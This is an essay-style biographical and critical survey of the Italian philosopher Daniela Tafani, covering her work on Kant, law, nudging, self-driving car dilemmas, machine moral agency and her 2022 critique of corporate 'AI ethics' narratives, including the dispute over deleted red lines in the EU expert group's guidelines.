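# Daniela Tafani: from Kant scholarship to the criticism of AI ethics

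## Training, university posts and work on Kant

Daniela Tafani is an Italian philosopher who teaches at the University of Pisa. She first worked on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and the philosophy of law, and since about 2019 she has written mostly on the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). People read her mainly for her attack on "AI ethics", which she regards as a story that suits technology companies and helps them avoid legal regulation.

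According to her University of Pisa staff profile, *Daniela Tafani*, she studied at the University of Florence and then took the *perfezionamento* in philosophy, a doctoral-level course, at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa. She has also held a research fellowship at the University of Bologna. At Pisa she is a fixed-term researcher in political philosophy in the Department of Political Science, a post that includes teaching. Law 240 of 2010 replaced permanent researcher posts at Italian universities with contracts of a few years for new hires. Some of these contracts expire, while others lead to an assessment for an associate professorship.

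In 2018 Tafani obtained two national qualifications for associate professorships, one in political philosophy and one in moral philosophy. A national committee of professors awards these qualifications based on candidates' publications and records, and holders may then compete for posts at individual universities. In July 2026, Bologna Business School's *Daniela Tafani*, a profile of her as a lecturer there, still listed her as a fixed-term researcher. Her courses at Pisa include one on collective choice and public ethics and one on AI.

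### The ideas she takes from Kant

Kant held that morality rests on one supreme principle, the categorical imperative. An imperative is categorical when it binds people whatever they want. "Save money if you want to retire early" is not categorical, because it binds only people who want to retire early. Kant also reversed the usual order of explanation in ethics. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Immortalità dell'anima e sommo bene* explains that he established the moral principle first and then derived the idea of the good, instead of deriving duties from an idea of the good.

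In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant stated the principle in several ways, two of which matter for Tafani's work. One is the universalisation test. A person takes the rule she proposes to act on, which Kant called her maxim, and asks whether she could will it without contradiction as a law for everyone. In Kant's example, a man who needs money thinks of borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan by making one. His maxim would destroy the practice it depends on, so he cannot will it as a universal law, whether or not this particular lie would hurt anybody.

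Some maxims fail in another way. Kant thought that a world where nobody helps anyone else is conceivable, but that no one who might one day need help could will it. He therefore distinguished perfect duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, from imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave people some room to decide whom to help and how much.

The other version of the principle forbids treating people merely as means. A customer uses a baker as a means to get bread, but the baker knows this and has purposes of his own. The lender in Kant's example cannot agree to the borrower's plan, because it works only if he does not know about it. The ban rests on a distinction between persons and things. A thing has a price and can be replaced by something of equal value. A person has what Kant called dignity, which has no equivalent, because she can set her own ends and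 act on a moral law that her own reason gives her.

Happiness plays no part in either version. Kant nevertheless thought that good people must be able to hope for it, and he used the term "highest good" for a state in which people are virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue. The Stoics had taught that being conscious of one's virtue is happiness, and the Epicureans that pursuing happiness prudently is virtue. Kant rejected both views. But if virtue and happiness are different things, nothing in the ordinary course of nature guarantees that they will go together.

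### Virtue and happiness

This problem is the subject of Tafani's first book, *Virtù e felicità in Kant* ("Virtue and happiness in Kant"), a revised thesis of about 140 pages that Olschki published in 2006. She examined how Kant tried to combine virtue and happiness in the idea of the highest good, and she treated his ethics as changing over time. According to Olschki's summary, she focused mainly on changes in his view of the reality of the highest good and of God's existence. Besides his published works, she used his lectures, which survive largely in students' notes, and his "reflections", the handwritten notes he left behind. An excursus traces the origin of the concept of eudaemonism, the kind of ethics that makes happiness the basis of morality and that Kant opposed.

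The lectures are useful for a history of this kind because they show what Kant thought between books. In *The Highest Good and Its Crisis in Kant's Thought* (2022), Luca Fonnesu, a moral philosopher at the University of Pavia, quotes a 1784 lecture in which Kant called the theory of the best possible world an indispensable hypothesis for morality. That links the highest good to Leibniz, who had argued that God created the best of all possible worlds. Fonnesu covers much of the same ground as Tafani and gives his own interpretation of how far Kant's views moved.

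Fonnesu argues that in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) Kant still needed God and a future life to explain why anyone would act morally. Without them, people would admire moral ideas but not act on them. The *Groundwork* (1785) supplied a different motive, respect for the moral law itself, and morality no longer seemed to need the highest good. Kant brought the highest good back in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he made it a duty to promote it. He argued that anyone with this duty must assume the conditions that make the highest good possible, namely a just God, who matches happiness to merit, and an immortal soul, which has endless time to approach moral perfection. Kant called such assumptions postulates, which theoretical reason can neither prove nor refute.

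Fonnesu finds the construction shaky. Kant never derived the duty to promote the highest good, and it is hard to see what a person could do to match happiness to virtue when she cannot be sure even of her own virtue. Kant also admitted that the highest good might come about in nature without God, though he thought human reason could not understand how. Fonnesu dates the break to 1791, when Kant published an essay on the failure of every philosophical theodicy, or attempt to defend God's wisdom against the evil and injustice in the world. The highest good had been Kant's own answer to injustice, so it failed too. By the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), virtue had become its own reward, and the phrase "highest good" appeared only once, referring to perpetual peace, which people must bring about through politics.

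Fonnesu refers to Tafani's book respectfully but briefly. In one footnote he cites it, along with a 1994 study by Pauline Kleingeld, for its attention to the development of Kant's thought. In another he notes that she had already mentioned the German scholar Erich Adickes's 1920 argument that Kant, at the end of his life, saw the highest good as a utilitarian flaw in his ethics. Both have held office in the Italian Society of Kantian Studies. Tafani is its vice-president, according to her profile at the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin where she is a fellow. Fonnesu was the society's president from 2016 to 2022, according to the University of Pavia.

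Not everyone accepts that Kant gave up the religious version. In *Restoring Kant's Conception of the Highest Good*, Pasternack (2017) reports that most scholars have come to believe Kant moved from a theological to a more secular idea, and he reassesses that view. He finds Kant's most sophisticated account of the highest good in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), published two years after the essay in which Fonnesu sees the collapse. Fonnesu counts only a few uses of the term in *Religion* and gives them little weight. The two disagree mainly about what Kant still believed in the 1790s, and less about whether his view changed.

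### Telling a state from a band of thieves

Tafani's other early subject was law, particularly punishment. She published an article on Kant and the right to punish in 2000 and one on law, coercion and punishment in Johann Gottlieb Fichte in 2004. In 2011 she published a volume in German on the legal philosophy of German idealism, *Beiträge zur Rechtsphilosophie des deutschen Idealismus*.

The title of her next book, *Distinguere uno Stato da una banda di ladri* (Tafani 2014), comes from Augustine, who asked what states are without justice, if not great bands of robbers. Tafani puts the question in modern terms: what distinguishes a tax collector who demands money under threat of a penalty from a bandit who demands the same sum at gunpoint? (Bologna Business School wrongly dates the book to 2011; the copyright page gives 2014, and the notes cite works from 2013.) Defenders of natural law answer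 that justice makes the difference. Legal positivists define law as what some authority has laid down and can make effective, but a mafia's code can also be very effective.

Before Nazism, Tafani writes, philosophers as different as Benedetto Croce and Hans Kelsen could light-heartedly accept that nothing in the concept of law separates the two. Croce interested her because he rejected the usual ways of telling law from morality so thoroughly. He argued that law concerns intentions as well as outward behaviour, since no statute punishes an accident as murder. He also denied that coercion distinguishes law from morality, because one can kill a man but cannot force him, and a man who gives in to a threat has still chosen to give in. Croce himself placed law in the sphere of the useful, which he called economic. Tafani corrects him on Kant, who held that the concept of a right already contains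 the authority to compel others to respect it, so that coercion is more than an aid to law.

After 1945, German courts wanted to deny that Nazi statutes had ever been law, but without retroactive legislation. Many jurists and philosophers returned to natural law or argued that only extreme injustice makes a law void. Postwar constitutions offered another solution by placing basic rights above ordinary legislation, so that an unjust statute could be invalid by the legal system's own standards.

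Tafani is sympathetic to the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that a wicked law applied by the courts was still law, and that a state which wants to cancel its effects should do so openly, with a retroactive statute. The drawback is that retroactive laws are themselves a kind of injustice. But on this view, critics of a law have a second argument available. Someone who objects to free-market legislation in a country whose constitution recognises a right to work can first argue that it is unconstitutional and, if the courts disagree, can still call it valid but unjust.

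### Nudges and brain scans

In *Das Recht auf unsinnige Entscheidungen* ("The right to senseless decisions"; Tafani 2017), she turned to libertarian paternalism, the doctrine of economist Richard Thaler and lawyer Cass Sunstein that governments and private bodies may steer people towards their own good as long as they leave them free to choose otherwise. The standard example of such a "nudge" is a cafeteria that puts healthy dishes where customers see them first. The case for nudging starts from psychological research showing that people put off unpleasant tasks and that the wording of options affects what they choose. Thaler and Sunstein infer that people often have no clear preferences for a government to respect.

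Tafani does not dispute that people reason badly, but she argues that the doctrine contradicts itself, because if people have no preferences before they choose, nobody can claim to help them get what they want. In her view, people have many, often conflicting preferences with no fixed order. The paternalist supplies the order by declaring that their "true" wishes are those of a perfectly rational person. She adds that the promise of gentleness is weak, because Thaler and Sunstein themselves place nudges and compulsion on a single scale according to the burden they impose. Where welfare is the only measure, a serious enough mistake will justify strong pressure.

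Thaler and Sunstein answer that some influence is unavoidable, since the cafeteria has to put the food in some order. Tafani replies that only the influence is unavoidable, not the paternalism, because the manager could arrange the dishes at random. This refutes the claim that there is no alternative, but it does not explain why a random order would be better than a healthy one. For that she needs a premise they do not share, that adults have a right to make bad decisions about their own lives. She also draws a different lesson from human weakness, that the law could protect people from manipulation.

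Her later article on the neuroscience of moral judgement also sets a science of human behaviour against rights. Tafani (2021), in *Scienza, filosofia e politica*, mainly criticised the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had argued that judgements about duties and rights rationalise emotional reactions, while judgements about consequences come from genuine reasoning. Greene and others used Kant as their example of a philosopher who deduces right and wrong from pure logic. Tafani calls this a colossal misunderstanding and suspects that they confused Kant with Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who did give logical reasoning a central role in moral judgement.

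She points out that Kant thought ordinary people know what is right as readily as they tell their right hand from their left. In his view, they need philosophy because they are tempted to make exceptions for themselves and then justify them. On this reading, the universalisation test relates to everyday moral knowledge as the rules of grammar relate to a native speaker's ability to recognise a correct sentence. She borrows this comparison from the American philosopher John Rawls and also uses it against Greene. She argues that he would need an independent standard of correct moral judgement to show that people's intuitions about duty are errors, and that a brain scan cannot provide one.

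Tafani objects on political grounds to Greene's view that it makes sense to speak of rights only once a society has settled and guaranteed them. People still fighting for a right would then have nothing to appeal to, and she calls the result an ethics of the status quo. She acknowledges that it would be unfair to describe the whole field this way in 2021, since most researchers had by then accepted that data about the brain do not yield moral conclusions without an added moral or philosophical premise.

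Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim, a well-known difficulty for anyone who presents him as siding with common sense. Tafani raises the problem herself and links it to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philippa Foot, who invented the example, gave duties not to harm priority over duties to help, a distinction that Tafani traces to Kant's perfect and imperfect duties. Tafani had already written about the same dilemma in the programming of self-driving cars.

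## First papers on machines and morality, 2019 to 2021

Tafani's first paper on machines, *Dilemmata der Maschinen* ("Dilemmas of machines"), came out in German translation in 2019. An expanded Italian version, *Sulla moralità artificiale* ("On artificial morality"), followed in *Rivista di filosofia* in 2020. According to the papers' notes, she last consulted her web sources on 18 April 2019 for the first and 13 December 2019 for the second. In both she asks what a self-driving car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable, and whether that is a sensible question.

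Her target was machine ethics, the research programme that tries to give machines moral principles or a procedure for moral decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2007), who were among its founders, justified it in *Machine Ethics* by pointing out that what machines do already has ethical consequences, and that ignoring this could have serious repercussions. Tafani opened her paper with a later remark by Susan Leigh Anderson that the project depends on the belief, or the hope, that ethics can be made computable. She followed it with the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's observation that a child with a hammer will find that everything needs hammering.

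### From Foot's tram to the self-driving car

Tafani objects to taking a thought experiment out of the argument it belongs to. She has nothing against thought experiments themselves, which let philosophers work out a doctrine's most extreme consequences and see whether anyone will still accept them.

Philippa Foot's tram comes from a 1967 article about abortion. Catholic moralists relied on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that she may not aim at. Foot asked whether this distinction separates permissible acts from impermissible ones. She imagined a judge who can prevent a massacre by rioters only by having an innocent man executed, and the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. It seems wrong for the judge to have the man executed and right for the driver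 to steer, though each would sacrifice one life to save several.

Foot explained the difference without double effect. She gave priority to duties not to harm, which rules out the execution. The tram case had an easy answer in her article, because the driver will harm somebody whatever he does and so should harm as few people as possible.

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the "trolley problem" in 1976, and moral philosophers and psychologists produced many variants. Writers on self-driving cars later applied it to the vehicles. They reasoned that a human driver in an emergency reacts by instinct, while a computer has time to choose, so somebody must decide beforehand whom it should hit. Signorini's *Cervelli e carrelli*, for example, presented the open problems of self-driving cars as modern versions of ancient ethical dilemmas. The American philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that will kill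 both an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old grandmother unless it swerves into one of them.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put such questions to the public through the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decided the outcome of crashes. The scenarios varied nine factors: people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal or illegal crossing, fit or less fit, high or low social status, and whether the car swerved or stayed in its lane. The game collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players strongly preferred to save children over old people. They had weaker preferences for women over men, business people over the homeless and athletes over the overweight.

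The researchers thought policymakers should be ready to justify any departure from the strongest preferences, such as the one for children, but they did not want governments simply to adopt these results. Some of them also proposed a system that would combine people's votes into decisions for the car when no technical solution, legal rule or settled moral truth was available.

### A question the law forbids

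Tafani challenges that last condition. Lin and the MIT group assumed that the law had not yet dealt with the choice of victim, so ethics or a survey would have to come first. Tafani replies that the law contains no ranking of lives because it forbids one in states whose constitutions protect the rights to life and non-discrimination. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly prohibits discrimination based on age.

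Lin knew that the German and American constitutions prohibit age discrimination, but he thought it better to kill one person on a discriminatory basis than to kill two. Tafani answers that programmers must then also prepare for the choice between a white child and a black child, or between a Catholic and a Jew, and wait for the results of the next worldwide poll. She cites the philosopher Derek Leben's comment that the MIT experiment measured people's prejudices more than their moral judgement.

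Her main legal authority is a 2006 ruling by the German Federal Constitutional Court. A 2005 law had allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The court struck it down because killing the passengers to protect a larger number of people would treat the passengers as mere things and as means to an end. Tafani recognises in this reasoning Kant's ban on using people merely as means. She concludes that postwar constitutions, with their basic rights, took a side in the argument over moral principles and that programmers have to respect it, despite the complaint that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on any.

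An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry applied the ruling to cars in 2017. Its code prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. The commission also rejected the principle behind an "ethical knob", with which owners could set their cars to be altruistic, impartial or selfish. It held that people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who did not help create them.

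According to the same code, however, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Tafani does not quote this sentence, which matters because her argument works better against choosing victims by their characteristics than against choosing by number. It is not obvious from the code whether a car that turns away from five people towards one is reducing injuries or sacrificing somebody. A ban on discrimination also leaves Lin's car without instructions. The car could swerve at random, which is how Tafani had dealt with the cafeteria in her paper on nudging, but she does not suggest it here.

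Instead she doubts the case will arise in that form. Every outcome in the thought experiment is certain, but nobody knows how people in real traffic will react, so engineers have to estimate risks and set safety standards for avoiding collisions and keeping in lane. She mentions one proposal that the car should simply brake in all these cases, and another, by the Italian philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, to keep autonomous vehicles in separate traffic.

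### The hospital thermostat

Tafani also denies that the car decides anything in the moral sense. She argues against Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who defended a "mindless morality" for artificial agents in 2004. In their account, anyone who describes a system chooses a level of abstraction, which is the set of observable properties to consider. They argued that something is an agent if, at a suitable level, it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. A hospital thermostat that monitored patients' well-being and adjusted the heating accordingly could therefore be a moral agent, and a good one if it kept their well-being within a set limit.

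The thermostat example makes the theory sound sillier than it is. Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, and a definition based on behaviour avoids guessing at them. Many people and programs can also cause harm together when no single person has done anything blameworthy. Anyone who counts only responsible individuals as moral agents must then search for a culprit who may not exist, or treat the harm as bad luck. Floridi and Sanders could identify the system as the source of the harm and call for somebody to modify it or switch it off. They separated being a moral agent from being responsible, so they did not say that the thermostat was guilty.

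That separation worries Tafani. She accepts that one may describe action at any level of abstraction, but asks what follows in practice. She writes that manufacturers can only be enthusiastic about a theory that lets people stop looking for the responsible individual, and that in the end nobody may answer for what the machines do. This is a reasonable warning about how companies could use the theory, but it does not refute the theory, since one can call the thermostat an agent and still hold its maker legally responsible.

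Her point about adaptability is more damaging. A system seems to change its own rules only to an observer who doesn't know the code that governs the changes, so in her view Floridi and Sanders have treated the observer's ignorance as a property of the machine. She thinks the greatest danger in the debate is confusing opacity with moral autonomy. A neural network, a program that extracts patterns from large amounts of data, is hard to predict because people usually cannot explain the patterns it uses, not because it has hidden desires or intentions.

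Tafani also argues that anyone who leaves feelings and a body out of moral agency treats the mind as software that could run on anything. She regards this as a new version of Descartes's separation of mind from body, and thinks Floridi and Sanders brought back the "ghost in the machine" they had meant to get rid of.

Finally, Tafani argues that reserving moral agency for human beings protects the distinction between persons and things, which postwar constitutions adopted after the catastrophic experience of its absence. This argument needs another step, because constitutions protect people as holders of rights, and a newborn has rights without being able to make moral decisions. Someone could therefore call a thermostat an agent without lowering the status of any person. Tafani partly concedes this when she says that many who speak of machines' dilemmas make the opposite mistake of raising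 machines to the level of people. Others question the dividing line itself. In *L'agire macchinico fra natura e artificio*, Puggioni examines arguments for restricting AI on the ground that only humans are conscious, and finds in them a specifically modern idea of the human subject.

In 2020 Tafani concluded only that machines were not moral agents "in the current phase" of development, because they lacked awareness, desires, empathy and common sense. At the suggestion of an anonymous reviewer, she added a warning against letting ethics replace law, a survey replace moral judgement, and the opaque workings of machines replace human action.

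### Whether a computer could apply Kant's test

In *L'imperativo categorico come algoritmo* ("The categorical imperative as an algorithm"), Tafani (2021) names three features of Kant's ethics that attracted machine ethicists early on. Kant thought that moral judgements can be correct or incorrect and that we can use reason to determine which. He denied that there are several rival moralities or any genuine moral dilemmas, so a programmer would not have to choose between systems or deal with cases that have no answer. He also offered a logical criterion, the universalisation test, which involves looking for contradictions, a task computers can perform.

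Tafani nevertheless maintains that nobody can translate the test into an algorithm, and that it therefore cannot give machine ethics a criterion for moral judgement. One obstacle to such a translation is an objection Elizabeth Anscombe raised in 1958, that the test is useless until somebody settles which description of an action is relevant. The rule "I will make a false promise whenever I need money" fails the test, but "I will make a false promise to a lender with red hair on the first Tuesday in May" may well pass, because promising would survive so rare an exception. A program would have to recognise that the second rule is a dishonest description of the first, and the test provides no method for doing so.

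Kant described a related difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. If people needed rules for applying rules, he wrote, they would need further rules for applying those, so he treated judgement as a talent that one can exercise but not learn from instructions. The duty to help others raises a further problem for a programmer. To derive it, the program would need information about what a vulnerable being must want, because the duty does not rest on a logical contradiction.

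The American philosopher Thomas Powers was more hopeful. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), he reformulated Kant for machine ethics and considered three ways the categorical imperative might work. In the simplest, a computer would deduce actions from facts and check them for consistency. The second adds commonsense reasoning in a "non-monotonic" logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, one infers that a bird can fly, then withdraws the inference on learning that it is a penguin. In the third, moral deliberation resembles revising a set of beliefs, where a new rule has to fit with those already accepted.

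In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers himself granted that a consistency test might be vacuous, forbidding only the most obviously contradictory maxims. His richer versions try to supply the background knowledge that the bare test lacks, but somebody has to choose that knowledge, and the moral verdict then depends largely on it. Tafani and Powers therefore agree more about what a computer can calculate than about whether the result would still be Kant's test.

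The German Kant scholar Dieter Schönecker rules out a Kantian machine for a different reason. In *¿Puede la razón práctica ser artificial?* ("Can practical reason be artificial?"), he argues that a human being needs moral feelings to know that the moral law is binding. He then uses the "knowledge argument" against the view that minds are purely physical or functional. In the usual form of this argument, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour still learns something when she first sees red. Schönecker concludes that computers have no feelings and therefore no practical reason. Even a perfect universalisation program would fail by his standard, because it could not know why the result mattered. His argument is broader than an objection to one algorithm, but it depends on a much-disputed position in the philosophy of mind.

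Tafani wants machine ethicists to keep Kant's idea of the human being as an end in itself, which many constitutions have made a legal limit on how anyone may program machines. She also takes from him a warning against regarding machines as agents in the human sense, when they are things that follow programmed or learned rules. For Kant, a moral agent can set its own goals, and can represent a norm to itself and then respect or violate it.

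Fabio Fossa, an Italian philosopher of technology whom Tafani cites with approval, drew a similar distinction but left more scope for machine ethics. Fossa (2020), in *Etica funzionale* ("Functional ethics"), begins with what happens when people delegate a task. Someone choosing videos for a friend's children would leave out offensive ones without thinking much about it. When a recommendation algorithm chooses the videos, the task still has this moral part, and designers have to provide for it somehow.

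Fossa argues that human beings both act on values and work out what their values should be, whereas artificial agents only carry out values that people have given them. He therefore rejects the common picture of a scale on which machines gradually approach full moral agency. To the objection that a machine-learning system might find values in its data on its own, he replies that if a mortgage-approval system rejected applicants because of their skin colour, people would check the data, and nobody would take the result as evidence against the value of non-discrimination. Fossa concludes that critics of artificial moral agents have refuted only the version that treats them as doubles of human beings, and that a modest machine ethics survives. Tafani took a similar position in 2020, allowing an ethics of machines in a "metaphorical" sense, as the duty of designers to build systems that violate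 nobody's rights.

### Dishwashers and driverless taxis

Tafani took a harder tone in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022). She wrote that applying the trolley problem to existing self-driving cars is like responding to a dishwasher that keeps flooding the house by devising an ethics of dishwashers, so that the machine can decide fairly whose room to flood. She now held that manufacturers encouraged the debate as marketing. She also claimed that driving on ordinary city streets requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do.

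As evidence she cited tests in which the cars hit every oncoming vehicle in their lane and a third of the cyclists who crossed in front of them. These figures match those the American Automobile Association published in May 2022 after testing ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive person at the wheel. The results were a good reason not to trust such systems to drive alone, but they provided little evidence about vehicles designed to drive without anyone.

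On 20 November 2022 Tafani returned to the subject in a message to the Nexa Center's mailing list. She wrote that if an engineer asked her whether her new house should collapse onto the nursery next door or onto the supermarket, she would change engineers. She added that when she wrote her 2020 paper, she had not yet understood that self-driving cars would appear only on dedicated roads, where they would not need common sense. In that paper she had mentioned Tamburrini's idea of separate traffic in a footnote, as one option among several. Giacomo Tesio, whose views came up on the same list, also thought that such vehicles needed separate roads and control towers instead of ethics.

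The prediction was wrong, and in the Phoenix area it was already wrong when she made it. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in October 2020, on ordinary roads. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, than would be expected from human drivers in the same places. The taxis keep to areas that the company has chosen and mapped, and staff can advise them remotely, but they drive without AGI on city streets with cyclists and jaywalkers.

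This weakens the dishwasher comparison most, because the comparison depends on the machine being broken. When a car works, it is reasonable to ask what it should do in the rare crash it cannot avoid. Her legal argument does not depend on the state of the technology, and it has more practical importance now that companies operate such cars. A manufacturer that ranked pedestrians by age would violate the same rights however well its cars drove. A good safety record also does not make a car a moral agent, any more than it makes a lift one. Her 2020 advice to discuss risk instead of dilemmas has also held up well, though engineers who follow it still face moral choices, such as how much extra danger to passengers to accept to give a cyclist more room.

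## The 2022 case against "AI ethics" and the replies to it

In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, published on 7 October 2022, Tafani criticises a family of stories about machine learning, the practice of building software by fitting statistical models to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Self-driving cars are one of her examples. Employers, banks, universities and courts also use machine learning to make decisions about people, and it has harmed many of them. According to the stories, these harms are technical faults that fairer algorithms and company principles can fix. Tafani thinks the stories are wrong about both the machines and ethics.

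In 2021 Tafani still saw value in research on machine ethics, although she denied that anyone could turn Kant's test into an algorithm. A year later she was willing to leave the ethics of artificial moral agents to science fiction writers, "at least for the moment". Her earlier papers had mostly described mistakes by philosophers and engineers, but she now wrote of imposture by companies that profit from it.

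The article appeared in the *Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica*, an online journal of political philosophy that dates from 2000. It is an overlay journal, which selects and presents articles stored in open repositories. Since 2012 it has experimented with open peer review, in which readers comment on articles in public. Under the journal's rules, readers register, preferably under their own name or a known pseudonym, and attach comments to specific blocks of text. A moderator checks only each person's first comment. The journal's curators include Tafani herself and Maria Chiara Pievatolo, a political philosopher at Pisa whose essay on distance teaching the article cites. Readers left six comments on the article, none of them on the sections about industry funding and AGI, which contain most of the argument. A fuller discussion took place on the Nexa Center's mailing list, where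 Tafani invited reviews on 14 October.

### Magical thinking

Tafani finds three habits of magical thinking in the way people talk about AI. One is animism, or treating a thing as if it had a mind. Her main example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Some psychiatrists took it for the beginning of automatic therapy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

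Tafani thinks people make the same mistake with language models, programs that produce text from statistical patterns in large collections of writing. A person who answers a question sensibly has usually understood it, so people assume the program has too. In her view, it understands no more than an old typewriter does. She likes the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli's suggestion to replace "artificial intelligence" with "SALAMI", short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences, because nobody would ask whether a salami has emotions.

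Another habit is to show a result while hiding what produced it, as a conjuror does. Companies talk about algorithms that learn by themselves and data in a "cloud", but seldom mention the pieceworkers who label the data, the electricity and water that data centres use, or the lake of toxic waste at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, where mining companies process rare earths. Tafani's last example of magic is the belief that software can predict what a particular person will do. She compares this belief to astrology, and it became the main subject of her later writing on law.

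The three claims are independent. Evidence about poorly paid labellers and polluted water supports the charge of concealment however clever the software is. The point about animism explains why people would credit a machine with understanding even if it had none, but it does not show that a given machine has none. ELIZA had so few rules that anyone who read them could see that it understood nothing, but a large language model cannot be read that way, so Tafani needs a separate argument. She takes one from the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. Tafani (2024) repeated the three features almost unchanged in *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di IA*, a set of lecture slides.

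### Tobacco money and the pickpocket

Tafani argues that such stories spread because large technology companies pay for most of the research on AI ethics and so influence its questions, results and even tone. Reuters had reported in 2020 that Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone". She also describes "cultural capture", in which companies influence regulators and researchers by shaping how they see a problem rather than by paying them. For example, regulators who have learned to think of discrimination as a flaw in an algorithm will ask for a better algorithm without considering whether to forbid the automated decision.

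Tafani borrows the comparison with the tobacco industry from Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). The Abdallas found that, in computer science departments at four leading North American universities, more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. That is a serious conflict of interest, but it does not support Tafani's statement that these companies fund AI ethics "almost entirely". Tobacco companies paid to cast doubt on the established fact that smoking causes cancer, whereas money in AI ethics would have a less visible effect, mainly on which questions researchers think worth asking.

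Tafani's own bibliography suggests that the capture is incomplete. At least six of the works in it come from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in algorithms, including a study of corporate capture at FAccT and the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over that paper, which supports Tafani's claim that companies punish dissent. But the episode also shows that company employees could write the kind of criticism Tafani wanted.

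Tafani argues that the result is "ethics washing", the use of ethical talk to protect a reputation and avoid legal regulation. She takes the term from Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Debates about the moral dilemmas of future machines suit this purpose because they cost the companies nothing. She says the same of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. In her view, both distract people from what the companies are taking from them now.

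She objects to the present effects of talking about long-term dangers, but she doesn't argue that the dangers are unreal. A company could misuse a well-founded worry as easily as a foolish one. Someone who thinks advanced AI may become dangerous can also want to stop a bank from using a bad credit model, and may want binding law in both cases.

### Who deleted the red lines

On 23 October 2022 Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at Pisa, replied on the Nexa list. He agreed that algorithmic decisions are a political issue and said that Moshe Vardi, a prominent American computer scientist, did too. But he blamed the European Commission's expert advisers and the people behind the draft AI Act, which he called idiotic, more than the companies. He feared that Europe would spend heavily on authorities and certificates, burden small firms, and invest very little in the technology while others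 made extraordinary progress.

Tafani answered that other experts, some from industry, had steered the Commission's experts, which she called a classic case of regulatory capture. She quoted the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had set up this group in June 2018 to draft ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

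Metzinger had published his account in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, gently asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" as well, and the published text referred only to "critical concerns".

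A member of the expert group who signed himself "s." disputed this. He was Stefano Quintarelli, who invented the SALAMI acronym and is listed among the thread's participants. He recalled that Metzinger came to few meetings, once with a film crew, and that Metzinger's red lines concerned superintelligence and conscious machines. By his account, the group had written two pages on these subjects but replaced them with a footnote, because almost all the members considered them as credible as the chemtrails conspiracy theory. Quintarelli had spent a Saturday morning consulting colleagues about changing "science fiction" to "unrealistic" in the footnote. He added that the members were unpaid, organised their own work without interference, and had even chosen to discuss autonomous weapons, though defence was outside their remit. He also confirmed what another member, Barry O'Sullivan, had said on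 social media, that Metzinger had signed the guidelines without recording a dissent.

The two men seem to be describing different deletions. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group in 2019 and reported both deletions in *No red lines*. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to withdraw if the passage on long-term risks stayed in, so academics as well as companies wanted it removed. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC supported Metzinger on the other deletion, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their associations, and four were experts in ethics.

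The group's documents show the softening, though not who caused it. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of 18 December 2018 already use the heading "critical concerns", with a note that members had not agreed on that section. The draft still contains the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final guidelines of April 2019 omit that sentence and allow scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for a panel at the European Parliament that March that no non-negotiable red lines remained. This is slightly too strong, because the final guidelines rule out systems for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

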